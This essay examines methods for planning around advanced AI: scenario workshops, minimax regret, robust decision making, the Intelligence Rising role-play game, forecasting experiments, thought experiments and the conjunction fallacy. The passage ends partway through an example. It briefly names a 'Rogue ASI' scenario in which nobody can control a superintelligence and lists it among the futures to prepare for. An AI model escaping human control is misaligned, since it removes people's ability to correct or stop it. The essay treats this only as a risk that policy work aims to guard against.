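On 26 March 2025, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry met in Ottawa to discuss what advanced AI might mean for national security. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, organised the workshop with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) describes how the workshop got from scenarios to recommendations.

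They used three uncertainties: how fast AI improves (five possibilities), whether people can control it (two), and whether many developers, two or only one are at the frontier (three). That makes 30 combinations, from which they chose five:

- **AI Stall:** AI hardly improves but becomes more reliable.
- **Precarious Precipice:** AI is very capable, and nobody knows whether superintelligence is close.
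- **Hypercompetition:** Two or more rivals control superintelligent systems.
- **Hyperpower:** One company or government controls the only superintelligence.
- **Rogue ASI:** Nobody can control the superintelligence ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence).

They preferred extreme futures because governments tend to neglect them. Although they consider it highly unlikely that people will control superintelligence by 2030, they included two futures in which this happens because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. If such control could still lead to war or tyranny, a government should know that before it supports an attempt to achieve it.

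For each scenario, they worked out the economic and security consequences and possible responses. They then compared the responses across all five scenarios and sorted them into two groups. "No regrets" actions would probably help in several or all scenarios. Examples are protecting computer systems against attack, improving the detection of new diseases and protecting whistleblowers. "Necessary bets" target the worst outcomes of a particular scenario. For Rogue ASI, these include the ability to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until there is enough evidence that people can control it.

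Planners normally carry out the "no regrets" actions and only prepare the others. Cass-Beggs and da Mota advise governments to consider starting on both kinds of action as soon as possible, because AI could advance suddenly and the stakes in the most challenging scenarios are extremely high. They say having no plan would be irresponsible even if the chance of human-level AI or superintelligence within five years were only 5%.

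Their list needs more work before a government could follow it. They call the costs of acting now "relatively modest" but do not estimate them. Some of the bets also conflict, so a government could draft policies for all of them but not fully apply them all at once. The bet for AI Stall is to promote rapid use of AI by removing regulations, while Precarious Precipice may require international limits on how much AI a society uses.

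The number of scenarios in which an action helps is also a poor measure of its value. Three of the five scenarios involve superintelligence because the organisers chose them that way. An action that helps in all three may still be useless if superintelligence does not arrive.

### Calculating regret

The Canadian workshop relied on judgement to sort its recommendations. A calculation can help when a decision-maker can score each option in each future. The following example is invented.

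A school authority has to decide what to do about AI tutors, chatbots that explain lessons and help with homework. It can ban them, allow them freely, or introduce them gradually, one year group at a time, while checking what pupils can still do alone. The board does not know whether AI will progress slowly, steadily or fast. It gives each option a score out of ten in each future:

| Option | Slow progress | Steady progress | Fast progress |
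|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Allow freely | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Introduce gradually | 4 | 6 | 5 |

If AI progress is slow, AI tutors keep making mistakes and pupils lose little by not using them. If it is steady, the tutors become good and pupils with free access gain the most. If it is fast, the tutors can do almost any homework, so pupils with free access stop practising. A ban also fails in that case, because pupils use the tutors at home.

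Regret is the number of points the authority loses by not choosing the best option for the future that occurs. Under steady progress, for example, the best option is free use, with 7. A ban scores 3, so its regret is 7 − 3 = 4. The rule known as minimax regret tells the authority to find the largest regret of each option and choose the option for which this is smallest:

| Option | Slow progress | Steady progress | Fast progress | Largest regret |
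|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Allow freely | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Introduce gradually | 2 | 1 | 0 | **2** |

Gradual introduction wins because the authority never loses more than two points by choosing it, even though it is the best option in only one future and the worst under slow progress.

Now suppose that a teacher on the board plays the fast future through step by step. The gradual approach depends on checking each tutor before pupils get it. If new versions come out every few weeks, the authority will always be checking an old one, and its results will say little about the tutors that pupils use at home. The board agrees and lowers the score for gradual introduction under fast progress from 5 to 1. The best score in that future is now only 1, and the regrets change:

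| Option | Slow progress | Steady progress | Fast progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Allow freely | 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| Introduce gradually | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Free use now ranks first, although its scores haven't changed. Every option does badly under fast progress, so the choice makes little difference in that future, and the ranking depends on the other two.

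Some people would rather choose the option whose worst score is highest. With the new numbers, this would favour a ban or gradual introduction, whose worst score is 1, over free use, whose worst score is 0. Unlike this rule, minimax regret does not let a single point in a future where everything goes wrong outweigh the four points by which free use beats a ban under steady progress.

The board can also calculate how far the disputed score can fall before the recommendation changes. Gradual introduction wins if its score under fast progress is above 2, and free use wins if it is below 2. The members therefore only have to agree on whether the checks would work well enough to keep the score above 2, and trying out the checks in a few schools could help them judge that.

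### Futures and options that nobody listed

The most obvious objection is that the actual future may not be among those compared. The school authority's three futures differ only in how fast AI progresses, and none includes a company that triples the price of its tutor once schools depend on it.

The Government Office for Science replies that it never meant its scenarios to be exhaustive, and that the real future will combine elements of several. This helps if the missing future is a mixture of its scenarios. But the office generally assumes that people will use AI more as it becomes more capable, though it acknowledges that restricted access, laws or habits could prevent this. None of its five scenarios describes very capable AI that few people use, and combining them would not produce that future.

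*Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes a method in which analysts choose a strategy and then use a computer to test it in a very large number of possible futures. Afterwards they look for what the futures where it fails have in common, and these shared conditions become the scenarios that people discuss. The analysts therefore do not have to guess beforehand which few futures will matter.

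The school authority can do something similar without a computer. With the original scores, adding a fourth future would make a ban the better choice if the ban were the best option in that future and beat gradual introduction by more than four points. The board can ask what could cause such a large gap. A sudden price rise might, if the schools had already dismissed their human tutors. To guard against this, the board could keep some of those tutors or negotiate a fixed price.

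RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) says that the research organisation uses robust decision making for water supply, energy and coastal protection. These fields often involve deep uncertainty, meaning that people do not know or cannot agree how actions, consequences and probabilities are related. A water agency can check its models of rivers and reservoirs against past droughts, but nobody has an equally well-tested model of how schools, companies and governments respond to AI. A computer can also vary only the factors that somebody has included in the model.

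Leaving out an option can matter as much as leaving out a future. With the original scores, the largest regret is 4 for a ban and 5 for free use, so the ban ranks higher. But if nobody had thought of gradual introduction, the best score under fast progress would have been 1. The largest regret would have been 4 for the ban and only 1 for free use, so free use would have ranked higher. The board should therefore look for further options before it trusts the ranking.

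### Probabilities and values behind the scores

CFG considered giving its scenarios probabilities but decided against it because it wanted readers to think about each future and the decisions that lead to it. Minimax regret does not use probabilities either. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) ask whether rules that favour robust choices implicitly depend on probabilities.

The school example gives some reason to think so. With the original scores, gradual introduction is one point worse than free use under slow or steady progress, but five points better under fast progress. It therefore has the higher average score if the chance of fast progress is more than one in six. If the board thought the chance was one in a hundred, it would be strange to base the decision on that future. By following the rule, the board implicitly assumes that fast progress is likely enough to deserve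 attention.

Convergence Analysis accepts that planners have to judge which scenarios are more likely when no strategy works in all of them. It sees scenarios and forecasts as complementary, because scenarios show which forecasts are worth making. The school authority only needs to know whether the chance of fast progress is clearly above or below one in six.

The scores also contain value judgements. The board lowered one score from 5 to 1 because the teacher had changed its mind about what would happen, but two members who agreed about what would happen could differ by just as much. Suppose that under fast progress, pupils in the gradual programme get worse marks than pupils elsewhere but can still write an essay alone. A member who cares most about independence might give this a 5, while one who cares most about marks might give it a 1. The first score leads to gradual introduction and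 the second to free use, and someone who saw only the result would not know that the members disagreed about what schools are for.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that when governments regulate advanced AI, scientists should estimate a system's risks and benefits, and a political process, ideally one that involves citizens, should decide how much risk is acceptable. Similarly, the school authority could ask teachers to predict marks and independence separately, then let the board decide how much weight to give each. If gradual introduction scores best under every reasonable weighting, the board can adopt it without agreeing on the weights. Otherwise, the members have to decide openly how many marks they would give up for pupils who can work alone.

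## The case for role-play

Anyone who writes or compares scenarios has to decide how every actor behaves, including rivals who are trying to outwit one another. *AI 2040*, for example, assumes that China would accept a deal. Advocates of role-play think one author, however expert, is bad at this, so they give each actor to a different person and let those people respond to each other.

In 1999 the New Zealand government split its remaining state electricity generator into three competing companies. Contact Energy, a private generator, wanted to know how the new market would behave, so its executives played the managers of the various companies in a series of trading simulations. The results conflicted so strongly with the executives' beliefs about the market that they ignored the exercise. One of Contact's managers later told the forecasting researcher Kesten Green that the exercise had been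 right and that ignoring it had been costly. The story, which Green (2002) recounts in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, is only an anecdote, but it raises the question of how people could act out something they did not believe.

One argument for role-play is that a role changes how a person reads the facts. In an experiment that Green describes, Babcock and colleagues told half the participants that they would represent the complainant in a legal dispute and the other half that they would represent the defendant, then gave everyone the same briefing. Each group interpreted the briefing in its own side's favour, and the two groups disagreed about what a fair judgement would be. A person who writes both sides' moves reads the briefing from only one position.

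Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, brought role-play to the study of AI's future. Drawing on earlier work, they recommend it when the outcome depends on several actors' decisions, nobody has a clear list of the options, and the actors are in conflict and expect large changes. A contest between the United States and China over advanced AI meets all these conditions.

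### A session of Intelligence Rising

Shahar Avin, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, began running informal role-plays about AI with colleagues in 2017. Players could choose almost any role and try anything they liked. This freedom produced varied stories but made patterns hard to see, so in 2019 the designers added fixed teams and rules. They adapted the resulting game, Intelligence Rising, for online play in 2020.

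Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, describe that later version. A session usually has 8 to 12 players. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and the others play technology companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Tencent or Baidu. Each team has a budget, some capacity for AI research, and scores for "soft power", "hard power" and "cyber power", which roughly mean influence, military strength and the ability to attack or defend computers. A turn covers two years and goes like this:

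1. The teams negotiate with one another.
2. Each team chooses up to two actions, which it describes in its own words, and divides its research capacity among projects. It can keep its actions or its research secret. No team knows what the others have chosen for that turn.
3. The facilitator settles all the actions together, using the teams' scores, dice and a good deal of personal judgement. Teams hear the results of their secret actions in private.
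4. The facilitator describes the new state of the world, including any problems that new AI products have caused.

A government with only two actions may have to choose between pursuing a treaty and seeking re-election. The facilitator also decides what is realistic. If the American team tries to nationalise a company, for example, it may have to pass an extra check that stands for opposition in Congress.

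Research advances through four levels. The highest is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that reaches that level can deploy its system, and a dice roll then determines whether the system is safe.

Suppose that late in the game, the United States and China agree to slow down, and the companies support them. The facilitator asks each team in secret whether it will keep its promise. Cheating is easier if the teams have put little effort into verification. Microsoft secretly continues its research. Chinese hackers find out, and China and Tencent attack Microsoft's computers together. This turn is invented, but the facilitators report similar moves from real games. An author writing the same story would know Microsoft's secret from the start and would have to pretend that China did not.

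After the last turn, the facilitator reveals everything the teams kept hidden. The players discuss how well they served the goals of their roles and which moves surprised them. They can also object to how the facilitator settled an action. Avin and colleagues consider this discussion crucial because it exposes the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge.

### What recurred in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 games, almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. Three of the four authors had helped design the game and had run these sessions. After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form describing what had happened and rating eleven themes, such as espionage and agreements between states, but only 17 games have one. The fourth author gave the facilitators their own forms to reread, had each of them list what they had learned, and helped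 them sort the lists into 12 groups of recurring events. The results are therefore mostly recollections, with "often" and "usually" in place of numbers.

Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events. In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked before the leader could finish. Teams rarely agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, and when they did, at least one team usually broke the agreement. In around a third of the most recent games, China seized Taiwan's chip factories, which set American companies back but did not stop AI progress. Several teams often reached the highest level on the final turn, and one unsafe system was then enough for the game to end badly. No team postponed deployment because of safety concerns, although the facilitator offered this choice in almost every game and many players knew the dangers.

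Some of these patterns say more about the rules than about the players:

| What recurred | What the rules contributed | What the players contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Governments fell behind companies | AI products cause new problems unless governments act early | Government teams mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared |
| Teams formed an American and a Chinese bloc | Each country has its own government and companies | The Chinese teams planned most of their turns together, though nobody had told them to |
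| Agreements broke down | Teams can cheat in secret | Usually at least one team cheated |
| Nobody postponed deployment | Teams have victory conditions, and the game is nearly over | Every team that could have waited went ahead |

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game to have companies race ahead of passive governments, so a minister can't cite the first pattern as evidence that governments will be too slow. The players' refusal to wait is more interesting because they had a real choice. But they also knew they would go home safely whatever happened in the game, and after an afternoon of racing towards an advanced AI, they may have wanted to see what it would do. A real chief executive would have to live with the consequences, though she might also have billions of dollars at stake.

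The designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, partly so that players would still recognise the politics at the end. They say this pace has since proved surprisingly accurate. The game was less accurate about companies because it left little room for start-ups, which went on to make many of the leading products. The designers also acknowledge that the facilitators regularly exchanged lessons during those years, so their three sets of recollections are not independent.

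Another limitation is that most players were young, educated and fairly affluent people from Europe and North America. Even Americans found it hard to switch from playing a Democratic president to playing a Republican one. Players usually portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States, which may be true, but the games mainly show how Westerners imagine the Chinese government. We can't learn from them whether Beijing would sign the deal in *AI 2040*. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, notes that role-play depends strongly on the expertise in the room.

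The games are more useful for finding weak points in a plan. An official with a draft treaty could give it to the teams and tell them to cheat. If the Microsoft team hides its research in a foreign subsidiary that the treaty doesn't cover, the official can close the gap, and it doesn't matter much whether one team in ten or nine in ten would have tried this.

### Role-players against experts

Green tested how often role-players are right on conflicts that had already ended. He disguised the names and some details, then asked people to choose the most likely decision from a list. Some were students who used only their own judgement. Others were experts in game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what others do. A third group, mostly students, acted out the roles of the people in the conflict, and the decision they reached counted as their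 forecast.

In the first study, which covered six conflicts, the role-players chose correctly 64% of the time, the game theorists 37% and the unaided judges 28%. Commentators suggested that some kinds of conflict might suit game theorists better. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) therefore added three conflicts of kinds that game theorists had chosen for their own predictions. In one, Syria had dammed the Euphrates in 1975 and was filling the reservoir, which left Iraq short of water. Both armies were gathering at the border when Saudi Arabia called the two sides together. Participants had to predict whether Iraq would declare war, bomb the dam, or get more water without a fight.

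These are the percentages of correct forecasts for the three new conflicts and five of the earlier ones:

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judges | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists and their government, over financial support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players and team owners, over pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker that wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
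| Two telephone companies, over a takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Managers of a steel company, over an investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee and her manager, over her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Syria and Iraq, over the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses and management, over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| **Average** | **28** | **31** | **31** | **62** |

The role-players did best in all eight conflicts, which few people would have predicted. Green and his colleague Scott Armstrong asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts, including academics, managers and police educators, how accurate they thought each method would be. The typical answer was 50% for game theorists and 40% for inexperienced role-players. Game theorists with at least five years of experience were right slightly less often than those with less.

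Still, eight conflicts is a small sample, and the averages depend on which ones are included. The first study had a sixth case, about a drug company, in which game theorists beat the role-players. Green reasonably left it out of the later comparison because the parties in it did not interact. Excluding it lowers the game theorists' average in the first study from 37% to 28%, but the role-players' only from 64% to 61%.

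The game theorists were also unpaid and spent less than 40 minutes on most of their forecasts. Green says that he was testing what game theorists do when they face a practical problem, so his results are weak evidence of what a carefully built model could achieve. Those who took longer were no more accurate, but an extra half hour is hardly enough to build such a model.

Role-play may also be more accurate because more people work on each forecast. In the first study, 933 role-players produced 158 forecasts, or about six people for each, while an unaided judge often worked alone. But in Green's later thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, forecasters who collaborated were apparently no more accurate than those who did not. Imagining the other side's position does not seem to be enough either, so the interaction between role-players seems to matter. Green and Armstrong's *Role Thinking*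 (2011) recommends having groups act out the situation instead, and such groups were right 60% of the time across nine conflicts.

In *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, Armstrong (2002) argues that the flaws in Green's first study favoured game theory, and that the real advantage of role-play is probably larger. Armstrong isn't neutral, since three of the six conflicts came from his own earlier research on role-play. Results from independent teams using new conflicts would be more convincing. Green also tested a cheaper alternative in his thesis, in which forecasters base their predictions on how similar past conflicts ended. They were right 45% of the time, worse than role-play but better than unaided judgement.

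### From nurses' pay to superintelligence

Green's role-players had two advantages that players of Intelligence Rising lack. They chose from a short list of possible decisions, which Green could write because he knew what the conflict was about and how it had ended. Nobody can write such a list for the arrival of superintelligence. The students also had some idea of how nurses and managers behave, whereas nobody has observed the head of a company that controls a superintelligence.

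The students had to predict only one decision, whereas a story about AI contains many, and each depends on the ones before it. If role-players predict each decision with 62% accuracy and their mistakes are independent, the chance that they get five in a row right is 0.62⁵, or about 9%. Real mistakes would not be independent, and some might not affect the ending, but a long game is still much less reliable than a single meeting.

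If a group of students plays the nurses' dispute and reaches a settlement, the settlement is the forecast. But some outcomes don't depend on decisions. Players can't find out by negotiating whether an AI system is safe, which is why Intelligence Rising needs dice. Rolling the dice gives players a sense of what it is like to take such a risk, but not an estimate of how large the risk is.

Besides accuracy, Avin and colleagues wanted their early games to reach surprising situations that ordinary forecasting tends to miss, so they suggested that about one action in ten should be something the player thought had only a 10% chance of happening. This makes sense for exploration, but it means that the share of games ending in war is not an estimate of the chance of war.

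Green's results give planners good reason to distrust a lone expert who predicts how an opponent will respond, because such experts did little better than chance in his experiments. The results give much less reason to believe the outcome of any particular game about AI.

### A thought experiment with several authors

*Might Wargaming be Another Instance Where "Anything You Can Do, AI Can Do Better"?* (2024), a paper written for a British conference on wargames, describes a wargame as an immersive thought experiment in which players use what they know to build an understanding of the situation and act on it. On this view, a session is valid if the players' decisions faithfully reflect that understanding, whether or not the decisions succeed. Green would count a wrong prediction as a failure, but here it could be a success if it revealed how an experienced official thinks.

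The biology department could try this with its story about smart glasses. In the written version, the person who controls the budget sees pass rates rising and cuts the demonstrators' hours. In the role-play, the staff give her part to a colleague from another department and tell him only the pass rates and how much he has to save. Somebody else plays a hospital manager who privately knows about a recent data leak. The students' representative wants the glasses in every examination.

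The colleague might cut the hours at once, as in the story. Or he might ask what the glasses cost, which the staff forgot to include, and offer to keep the demonstrators if the department buys fewer pairs. The hospital manager might mention the leak too late for the department to change its course. An author could invent all this, but she would have to think of each move herself and would have no particular reason to spoil her own plot. In a role-play, each player has a reason to look for a way around the others and does not know what they are hiding.

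It is also harder for a group than for an author to change one assumption, keep everything else the same and see what follows. If the department plays again with cheaper glasses, the colleague may decide differently just because he remembers the first round or is in a better mood. The wargaming paper points out that a player may decide differently even in an identical situation. It also warns that two players can make the same decision for different reasons, so the staff should ask the colleague why he cut the hours. If he did it because he was worried about his own department's money, the real budget holder may not do the same.

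The staff could invite the real official to play herself. She would know which figures reach her desk, although she might be kinder to the demonstrators in a game than she would be when the budget is due.

### Language models as players

The 43 games of Intelligence Rising took almost four years. Language models could play all the teams in an afternoon. A researcher could run the same game hundreds of times, changing one rule at a time, and no player would remember the previous round. This would remove one of the main disadvantages of playing with people.

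The wargaming paper argues that when a game is meant to assess and improve human decisions, AI can support the human players but not replace them. It could produce realistic documents and news footage, or help record and analyse what the players do. Designers could also simulate the game beforehand to estimate how likely each outcome is, then compare the players' decisions with that benchmark. The argument is convincing for training, since officials do not get better at handling a crisis if AI handles it for them. It is weaker when a planner only wants to know what governments might do, because whether the players are human then matters less than whether they decide as a government would.

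To find out whether a model decides as people do, researchers would have to give the same briefing and options to many human groups and to many runs of the model. They would then have to compare how often each option was chosen, not just which was most common. Suppose that six of ten human groups choose a blockade and four choose to negotiate, while the model chooses a blockade in all ten runs. The most common choice is the same, but a planner who used only the model would never see the negotiations. The researchers would also have to vary the situation, because a model could match people in one crisis for reasons that lead it to a different decision from theirs in the next.

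Even a perfect match would show only that the model plays like the human participants. If students from London play the Chinese government badly, a model that imitates them will play it badly too.

Testing a model fairly requires conflicts that are still undecided when its training ends. Green's eight conflicts have known outcomes and human results to compare with, but he published his work on them long ago, so the outcomes may already be in a model's training data, as with published literature reviews. With undecided conflicts, researchers could keep the human results from that test and rerun only the model's part after each new release, as long as the new model's training data didn't include the outcomes.

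## What a played-through scenario can and cannot show

People who write one scenario, compare several or act one out reach conclusions about a future they haven't observed. The biology department's staff work through their story about smart glasses and decide to protect the demonstrators' hours, but they collect no new data. They may have learned something, or they may only have convinced themselves that a good story is true. Philosophers of science have long argued over a similar puzzle, because physicists also draw conclusions from imagined experiments.

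### Galileo's cannonball

Philosophers' favourite example is Galileo's argument about falling bodies. Aristotle held that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones. Galileo imagined a light musket ball tied to a heavy cannonball. On Aristotle's view, the slower musket ball should hold the cannonball back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the cannonball alone. But the pair is also heavier than the cannonball, so it should fall faster. The contradiction disappears if all bodies fall at the same speed, and Galileo concluded that they do.

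Galileo probably never dropped anything from the Leaning Tower of Pisa, and doing so would not have helped him. In *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, the philosopher James Robert Brown points out that cannonballs do land before musket balls. Brown believes that Galileo grasped a law of nature directly, much as some mathematicians think they can see that an axiom is true. He argues that experience can't explain the discovery, because Galileo used no new observations, and that logic alone can't explain it either, because bodies might have fallen at speeds that depend on their colour. If red things fell faster than blue ones, no contradiction would arise, because tying two red balls together would not produce a redder one.

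John Norton's *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism* offers a more ordinary explanation, that a thought experiment is an argument in picturesque form. Its premises come from experience, though the author may not state them all, and its conclusion is only as good as the premises and the reasoning. Galileo's argument works without any picture. Suppose that a body's falling speed depends on weight alone and increases with it, that a slow body holds back a faster one tied to it, and that a tied pair counts as one heavy body. These assumptions contradict each other, so at least one is false.

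On this view, Brown's red balls show that Galileo's argument assumes a property that adds up when two bodies are joined, as weight does and colour doesn't. McAllister (2004), in *Thought Experiments and the Belief in Phenomena*, adds that the argument proves less than people usually claim. It shows that if speed depended on mass alone, it could not depend on mass at all. In air, speed also depends on a body's shape, volume and surface, so Aristotle's followers could fairly answer Galileo with reports of real falls.

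Other philosophers emphasise what happens in the reader's head. Nancy Nersessian thinks that people build a mental model of the situation and manipulate it. Norton gives an example from the research on such models. Somebody who hears that the fork is to the left of the plate and the knife to the right can picture the table and see that the fork is to the left of the knife, which nobody told her. Tamar Gendler, in *Galileo and the indispensability of scientific thought experiment* (1998), argues that reasoning about a particular imagined case can justify a conclusion that a plain argument from the same information could not. A stubborn Aristotelian could escape Galileo's contradiction by saying that the rule does not cover bodies tied together. Someone who pictures the two balls and the string will probably find this silly, because she has a sense of how such things behave that she has never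 put into words.

Norton replies that a mental model works only if it is built on a correct pattern. The table example works because objects in space are arranged that way, so the pattern functions as a premise.

### When imagination goes wrong

Norton thinks a good theory of thought experiments must also explain why some of them fail. He collects pairs of thought experiments that lead to opposite results, including one pair about a helicopter. A rotor produces lift by pushing air down, and the lift equals the mass of air it moves each second (*m*) times the speed of that air (*v*). Suppose an engineer doubles the rotor's radius and halves its speed of rotation. The new rotor sweeps four times the area, but the air moves half as fast, so twice the mass passes through each second. The lift is 2*m* × *v*/2 = *mv*, the same as before. If she repeats this forever, an infinitely large rotor that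 stands still will hold up the helicopter.

But a rotor that stands still produces no lift, and doubling its size any number of times doesn't change that. Norton argues that the endless series of doublings in the first version doesn't lead to anything physically possible, because lift requires moving air and at the limit none moves. The conclusion is therefore nonsense, even though each doubling was fine. Forecasters can make a similar mistake when they extend a curve, as in the model behind *AI 2027*, where infinitely many doublings took only 50 months.

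Norton also imagines an electric motor that drives a generator, which powers the motor. A shiny brass meter shows that the machine produces more electricity than it uses. The machine is easy to picture, but it would violate the conservation of energy. The brass makes it more vivid without providing any evidence that it could work.

Plausible stories about institutions can also reach opposite conclusions. In the department's story, rising pass rates lead the budget holder to cut the demonstrators' hours. In another writer's version, the same rise could attract twice as many applicants and lead her to hire more demonstrators. Norton's account suggests looking for the premise on which the stories differ, in this case whether the budget depends on pass rates or student numbers. The staff can ask the budget holder which it is.

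### From falling bodies to budgets

Brown's theory offers the least support for scenarios about society. He claims direct insight for only a small number of thought experiments, and it would be odd to claim it for a scenario about a university's budget. If Norton is right, every conclusion about what people will do needs a premise about what people do, which someone must have learned from experience. A play-through can combine such premises in new ways and show what follows from them, but it can't supply a missing one.

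The theory of mental models gives more reason to trust experienced people. A budget officer who has been through twenty years of cuts may correctly sense that a plan will fail before she can say why, and a story can bring out this knowledge where a questionnaire would not. But her sense comes from budgets she has seen. Nobody has comparable experience of a company that controls a superintelligence, so anyone imagining how such a company would behave has to rely on patterns from elsewhere, perhaps from ordinary companies or films.

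McAllister raises a more basic problem. He argues that thought experiments count as evidence only for people who assume that stable regularities underlie actual events. Galileo made this assumption about motion. He treated air resistance and rough surfaces as accidents that hide the law, and when he could not eliminate them in practice, he removed them in thought. Historians disagree about whether they may do the same. Some economic and military historians look for regularities in human behaviour, so they can ask what a general would have done with better information. Others see history as a series of unique events and think such questions have no answer.

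Scenario writers have to side with the first group, at least for part of each story. It's reasonable to expect that an organisation under financial pressure will often cut work whose value nobody measures, but much less reasonable to expect a particular hospital to suffer a data leak in a particular year. Yet that leak may decide whether hospitals ban the glasses. Galileo could ignore air resistance because he wanted the law of falling bodies and did not need to know when a given ball would land. A planner who ignores accidents may leave out the event that decides the outcome, but has to invent any particular accident the scenario includes.

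### Deduction or world-building

Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, want to separate thought experiments from stories about the future. They write for researchers in human-computer interaction, who study how people use technology and often invent fictional products to provoke discussion. In a thought experiment, they say, the author sets up an imaginary case, and after that "there is no world-building, only deducing". The case doesn't have to be likely, but it must fit the question without making the answer trivial, the premises must be true, and each step must follow from them.

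Ajmani and colleagues' main example is the definition of a stakeholder in value-sensitive design, an approach in which designers consider the views of everyone who uses a system or is affected by it. They apply the definition to software that predicts whether a convicted person will reoffend. A judge who uses the software is a stakeholder, as she should be. But so is the owner of a private prison, who earns more if the software leads judges to lock up more people, and the definition gives designers no reason to disregard his views.

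They then imagine a divine alien whom the people of Earth have elected to make their laws. The alien lives light years away, never uses the software and isn't affected by it, so it isn't a stakeholder under the definition, even though it decides whether courts may use the software. The example is deliberately absurd, because with a human legislator readers could argue about whether she is affected indirectly, perhaps through her voters. The scenario will never happen, but it still shows that the definition leaves out legitimate authority.

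Ajmani and colleagues then test a narrower definition, under which people are stakeholders only if the system has a moral or contractual obligation to them. They conclude that this excludes the prison owner and includes the alien. The conclusion about the alien doesn't quite follow, because they state that the people elected the alien but not that the software has any obligation to an elected legislator. They number their premises, which makes the missing one easy to notice.

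Barendregt and Vaage (2021), in *Speculative Design as Thought Experiment*, are less strict. They study designers who build objects for imagined futures, and they too were sceptical at first about calling this work thought experiments. But they found that scholars define the term more broadly than they had expected, and they now think the comparison could help designers improve public debate.

The looser usage has its risks. Panda (2024), in *Thought Experiments in Design Fiction for Visualization*, had the language model GPT-4o write short stories and presented them as part of ten thought experiments about charts and graphs. One begins with the idea that people would draw different conclusions from a chart if they had more data. In the story, city planners see from their charts that rich districts have too many parks and poor ones too few. They therefore decide to build the next park in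 a rich district, and later realise that they needed more data. The decision makes no sense, because their charts already pointed to a poor district. The story reads well enough that a reader could miss this, and the instructions given to GPT-4o already contained its moral.

Playing through a scenario is mostly world-building, under the distinction Ajmani and colleagues draw. Each time the biology staff ask what happens next, they add an assumption about people, and it matters how likely that assumption is. Ajmani and colleagues also warn that a thought experiment can't reveal what people think, and say researchers have to ask them. Someone who writes that the students like the glasses is only assuming that they do.

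But some steps within a scenario are deductive. If the rules require all papers in a seminar to be comparable, and papers written with and without AI are not, then a lecturer can't offer both under those rules, however rare such lecturers may be. *AI 2040* reports finding a similar conflict in a draft, where governments willing to cheat signed a deal that nobody could check. Norton's definition covers both kinds of step, because he accepts arguments whose conclusions are only probable. Readers don't have to settle what to call the method, but they should ask which kind of step supports each conclusion.

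### Why a detailed story feels likely

People are poor judges of how likely a story is. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters at a conference to estimate the chances of various events in the following year. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely break off diplomatic relations. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be completely broken off. Every future with both events includes the break, so the combination can't be more likely than the break alone. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47% for the combination and 0.14% for the break alone.

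Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. An invasion gives a reason for the break, so the longer description makes a better story, even though adding an event cannot make it more likely. Their best-known example is about a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. When they asked students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement, 85% chose the second. Some critics say the students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. That objection is weaker against the result with the forecasters, because each of them saw only one of the two descriptions and estimated its probability.

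Advocates of scenarios could still interpret the forecasters' numbers in their own favour. Perhaps those who saw only the short description gave too low an estimate because they didn't think of an invasion, or of any other route to a break, and the story corrected that omission. The experiment shows that the two groups' estimates are inconsistent, but not which group was further from the truth.

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the political psychologist Philip Tetlock describes clearer evidence against scenarios. He asked experts to work through several possible futures for Japan and for Canada, where Quebec might have become independent. Thinking about how each future could come about led them to judge it more likely. Their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures then added up to more than one, so at least some of the estimates must have been too high. The effect was greater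 among experts who drew on many ideas than among those who explained most things by one big theory. Being open-minded may have made them more willing to believe each story in turn.

Suppose the biology staff give their three futures probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. They then write a page on each, and their estimates rise to 60%, 45% and 35%, which add up to 140%. Dividing each by 1.4 gives about 43%, 32% and 25%. These total 100%, though that doesn't make them accurate. If the staff had written only one story, their estimate for it would have risen and they would have had no total to check it against. This is a good reason for a team to estimate several futures side by side, even if it plans to develop only one.

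It may also help to ask about numbers of cases. Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave the combination the higher figure. When the question was how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% did so. The staff could therefore imagine 100 departments like their own and ask in how many each step would happen.

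### The arithmetic of eight steps

The department's story has about eight steps. Suppose that each has an 80% chance, given that all the earlier ones have happened:

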